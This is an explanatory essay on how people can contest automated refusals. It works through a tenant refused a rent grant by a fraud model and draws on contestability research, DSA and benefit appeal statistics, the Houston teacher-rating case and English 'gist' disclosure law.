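The tenant receives the refusal notice on 4 May and calls the next morning to ask for the evidence. The office sends the facts it used with their sources, the wording of its fraud rule, and a copy of the tenant's file. The account number is right, but nothing in the file suggests anyone has read the tenant's note about the housemates.

The tenant can now dispute both the facts and the rule. Separate tenancy agreements show that the three housemates rent their rooms individually and share an account only to pay the rent. The tenant can also argue that section 4 limits grants per household, whereas the office's fraud rule in effect limits them per bank account. An officer might accept one argument and reject the other, so the office should let the tenant make both.

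An officer who took no part in the refusal reviews the claim, with authority to pay it and a deadline of 12 May. If the officer accepts that the housemates are separate households and approves the grant, the policy layer would still block the payment because the score is still 0.83. The officer's decision therefore needs to override the score. The office also has to remove the fraud flag from the tenant's record, or it will cast suspicion on the next application. If the officer upholds the refusal, the tenant needs written reasons and an outside body to appeal to.

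The office then has to look for other tenants who lost money through the same mistake, since many won't appeal. It can start with the two applications that gave the same account, then search its log for refusals in which a shared account raised the score above 0.80. Abiri likewise argues that remedies should correct rules as well as outcomes.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways a challenge to a refusal can fail. A person may get no reason, or a reason without the evidence to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, reach a reviewer who follows no clear standard, or win without getting anything corrected. Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on the first failure and neglected the other four.

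### Evidence that should reverse a refusal

Advice on how to qualify next time assumes that the refusal was right, which is what a tenant who contests it disputes. An explanation of the model may not help the tenant show that the refusal was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves this for three common kinds of explanation.

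Suppose the office tells the tenant that the model would have allowed the payment if the overdue rent had been $905 instead of $900. A $5 difference shouldn't matter, so the model is presumably wrong in one of the two cases. But the error may be that it would allow the payment at $905, not that it refused it at $900. The explanation therefore shows at most that there is an error somewhere near the tenant's case. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is a weak reason to reverse a particular refusal.

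Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should reverse a decision by the operator's own standards. The simplest is proof that a fact was wrong. If the tenant can prove that the office recorded the wrong account number, and the model allows the payment with the correct one, the office can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model.

A tenant may also have relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as the tenancy agreements. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives a medical example. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The model may be wrong about him even if it is accurate overall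 and has correct facts about his diet.

The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models, known as predictive multiplicity. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the office trains 20 such models, of which 13 would block the tenant's payment and 7 would allow it. Whichever answer the recorded facts support, at least 7 of the 20 models are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this tenant:

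Pr(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that block, share of models that allow)

This evidence seems better suited to starting a review than to reversing a refusal. The 35% is the risk from picking a model at random, and if the facts support a refusal, the 13 models that block the payment are all correct. Models might disagree just as much about a fraudulent applicant near the threshold. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. Disagreement among models should easily meet the lower standard. A plausible note about housemates should meet it too, because the tenant shouldn't have to prove the whole case before anyone reads it.

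Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could be expensive because an operator would have to train several models and respond to any new evidence people submit. They say that an operator that can't support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision. The cost also depends on the technology. A housing office could probably train 20 conventional fraud models cheaply, but it couldn't train 20 versions of a vendor's large language model.

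### Letting the person test the decision

Stewart proposes that a refused person should be able to change the inputs and see what the system does. The person would ask for access within 30 days and could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made the decision. They would see the scores but not the model's internal workings. If a change that ought to be irrelevant reversed the outcome or moved the score substantially, the person could appeal and the operator would have to justify the difference.

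In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer could truthfully have told her that she needed more experience, and she would never have learned that the date affected her score. The housing tenant could similarly test a different postcode. If changing only the postcode released the payment, the tenant would have found a serious problem that an accurate notice about the bank account did not mention.

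To support the proposal, Stewart reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring, since lawyers turn down claims they can't prove.

The method may widen the gap further because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Such people were probably more likely to win anyway. The stronger argument for testing, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that a tenant can't show that a score is wrong without some way to check it.

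Huang and Grote also favour repeated tests, because an operator that provides a single explanation can choose one that suits it. However, the number of possible tests grows quickly, because some facts may affect the decision only in combination. A hiring model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same application. With ten suspect facts, ruling out every such problem would require testing 1,023 combinations. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge help people choose their tests.

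If a bank has recorded a mortgage applicant's debts incorrectly, it would be much simpler to show her the record than to let her test changes in the hope that one reveals the mistake. The housing office should also show people their records before offering them tests of any kind.

The main objection to testing is that fraudsters would use it too. A limit of 50 tests would do little to stop them if a model relies on ten yes-or-no facts, because ten tests would show the effect of changing each one. Accomplices could also share results. Stewart proposes that a licensed representative run the tests in fraud cases. Repeated queries can also reveal private information about the people in a model's training data, and Huang and Grote add that privileged people may be best placed to exploit what they learn. Operators could cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart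 wants regulators to carry out unannounced checks.

Stewart expects testing to add only a small percentage to the cost of running a system, partly because few people use similar rights. Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, equal to about 4% of the number of consumers with active credit. Demand is probably higher among people who have just lost a grant. But even if all 454 tenants above the fraud threshold asked for help and each request took an hour, one case worker could handle them all in about three months.

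For a small grant, a case worker could run a fixed set of tests and add any that the tenant requests. The tenant would learn whether the postcode mattered without receiving a tool for probing the fraud model.

### How existing complaint procedures perform

Legal scholars proposed a right to contest AI decisions before these three papers appeared. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that American proposals rely mostly on audits and other checks of whole systems. They argue for adding an individual right modelled on due process. An audit could show that the housing office's model is accurate on average without helping a tenant whose case it gets wrong.

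Kaminski and Urban compare several existing procedures, including the unusually specific American rules on credit card billing errors. The card company has to investigate within two billing cycles and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The GDPR states a right to contest but leaves the procedure largely unspecified, so a company could nominally comply by offering a form whose submissions nobody reads.

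Each appeal under an individual right reduces the savings from automation, and people with time and good advice are more likely to appeal than people facing eviction. The right also works badly for faults that victims can't recognise on their own. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* therefore proposes versions that groups could use. For example, a tenants' association could challenge the treatment of shared accounts without waiting for each housemate to appeal.

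The EU's Digital Services Act has tested appeals on a much larger scale. Article 20 requires most online platforms to handle complaints free of charge and to reverse unjustified decisions without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the outcomes, which can't be solely automated. Verfassungsblog (2024) notes that this wording seems to let staff supervise the process without examining every complaint. Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

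In February 2026, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* reported that users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and platforms had reversed 30% of them. Outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025.

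Appeals Centre Europe, an outside appeals body, reports more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). It was able to review the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default. Including these defaults would raise the reversal rate to 88%, but the increase would reflect the platforms' failure to cooperate rather than mistakes in their decisions.

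Users with suspended accounts fared particularly badly. They submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but Appeals Centre Europe received enough material to review fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those.

Winning an appeal may also change nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, covers another body, User Rights, where some of them work. Content ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases involving TikTok but only about 13% of those involving Meta's platforms. An outside reviewer for the rent grant would need the power to order payment and would need to be quicker than Appeals Centre Europe, which took an average of 65 days. Letting the applicant win by default would usefully penalize an office that withholds its evidence, provided the office had to pay.

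Benefit appeals usually give the reviewer that power. Under Medicaid's rules, a person can examine their file and have a hearing before an official who took no part in the original decision. The state must normally decide within 90 days. People who appeal before a cut takes effect can usually keep their benefits until the decision. That protection wouldn't help the tenant, who has no existing grant to keep, so the office has to decide faster or make a provisional payment if the scheme allows one.

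The reversal rate in benefit appeals covers only the denials that people appealed, so it doesn't show how often denials are wrong overall. In 2023, private Medicare plans denied about 3.2 million requests for prior approval, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed ones. Those reversals were less than 10% of all denials, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of them were wrong, to 98%, if all of them were.

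Even the 10% holds only if every reversal corrected a mistake, and some refusals may have been reversed because a doctor sent a missing document. A low reversal rate could mean that the original decisions were good or that reviewers approved them out of habit. To estimate its error rate, the housing office would have to draw a random sample of refusals, including ones nobody appealed, and ask an officer to decide each one again without seeing the earlier result.

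### What an operator can keep secret

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. HISD* concerned teacher ratings that the teachers themselves could not check. From 2011 the Houston school district rated many teachers by comparing their students' test results with statewide averages, and a teacher could lose their job over a low score. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and withheld its software, even from the district, as a trade secret.

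The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little anyone could verify about teachers' scores. The school district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would. The school district admitted that mistakes could occur but would not promptly correct them, because recalculating one teacher's score would be expensive and could change everyone else's.

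The court let the teachers' procedural due process claim go ahead. Under earlier decisions in that region, a teacher facing dismissal must learn the cause in enough detail to "show any error that may exist", and teachers could not do that with a score nobody could reproduce. But the court rejected the separate argument that the scores were an irrational way to judge teachers. It distinguished between whether SAS had calculated a score correctly and whether the score measured good teaching.

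The court also saw no need to make SAS publish its software. It thought the proper remedy was to stop the district from dismissing people on the basis of secret scores, which would leave the trade secrets intact. The district later settled and, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher who had no independent way to test or challenge them. A housing office could follow the same principle by letting its vendor keep the fraud model secret but not refusing anyone on its score alone. In the EU, a regulator or court decides how much the person may see, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

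Operators of fraud-detection systems worry that applicants who know the grounds for refusal will learn to evade them. This is a weak reason to withhold the scheme's eligibility conditions, because a tenant who learns about the asset limit and spends savings on overdue rent may then genuinely qualify. It is a stronger reason to withhold indicators that merely suggest fraud, since a fraudster who learns that shared accounts attract attention can open another account and still claim twice.

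When the grounds for a decision are sensitive, English law offers a compromise, which is to tell the person the gist of them. In *Doody*, Lord Mustill said that fairness will very often require telling a person "the gist of the case which he has to answer". The House of Lords applied a similar idea in *AF (No 3)* (2009) to terrorism suspects whose movements the government had restricted. The suspects had to know enough about the allegations to give their lawyers effective instructions, but the government could keep the details and its sources secret. In *Tariq* (2011), about an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, the UK Supreme Court held that people aren't entitled to a gist in every kind of case.

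Rent grants rarely raise national security concerns, so the housing office should always be able to give a gist. The table suggests how it could separate the two kinds of information.

| What the office can withhold | What it still has to tell the tenant |
|---|---|
| How much a shared account adds to the score | The account matches two other applications |
| The other applicants' names | There are two of them, and both applied in April |
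| The name of someone who reported the tenant | The report alleges that the tenant moved out in March |
| How the software links applications to one device | The office suspects that one person filed several applications, and on which dates |

The office can check whether a gist is sufficient by asking what an honest tenant could send in reply. A tenant accused of moving out in March can send an electricity bill for April, but one told only that "intelligence suggests irregularities" can only deny it. An independent reviewer should also see the withheld material, but can't replace the tenant's answer, because the tenant may be the only person who knows that a neighbour with a similar name moved out that month.

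If the office can't give a usable gist without revealing a valuable indicator, it should use the indicator only to decide which claims to investigate. It would then have to pay the claim unless it found a ground for refusal that it could disclose. Some fraudsters would get paid, but the office can estimate that loss at $900 a claim.

### Reviewing a fact, a rule or a classification

The right kind of review depends on what went wrong.

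| What went wrong | Example | Who can correct it | Other cases to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Someone mistyped a digit of the account number | A member of staff who corrects the record and reruns the check | Records from the same source |
| A rule | The asset rule counts a car, though the scheme counts only savings | Someone with authority to set the rule aside, or a court | Every refusal under the rule |
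| A classification | The model treats three housemates as one household | An officer who decides the question afresh | Other refusals with the same pattern |

Rerunning the software helps only if the refusal was based on a wrong fact. The office could do this on the day the tenant calls. But if the rule is unlawful, the policy layer will refuse the tenant every time, and a reviewer who may only check that it followed the rule will have to uphold the refusal. The tenant needs a reviewer who can compare the rule with the scheme. If the reviewer finds that the two conflict, the office should suspend the rule immediately instead of waiting for each tenant to make the same argument.

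A wrong classification is the hardest error to review because every recorded fact may be correct and the rule may be lawful. Running the model again would give the housemates the same score of 0.83. An officer therefore has to use the agreements and the tenant's account to decide whether the housemates live as one household, preferably before seeing the score.

Paying that tenant leaves the model unchanged, so the office has to collect its reversals and look for patterns. If officers find that 12 of the next 15 tenants with shared accounts are also housemates, the office should stop refusing such claims automatically and send them to an officer until it has fixed the model.

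The tenant shouldn't have to know which kind of error occurred. A tenant who writes "Those people are just my housemates" could be pointing to a wrong fact, a badly drafted rule or a wrong classification, and the office has the records to work out which. Its appeal form therefore needs only a question about what the tenant thinks is wrong and a way to attach documents.
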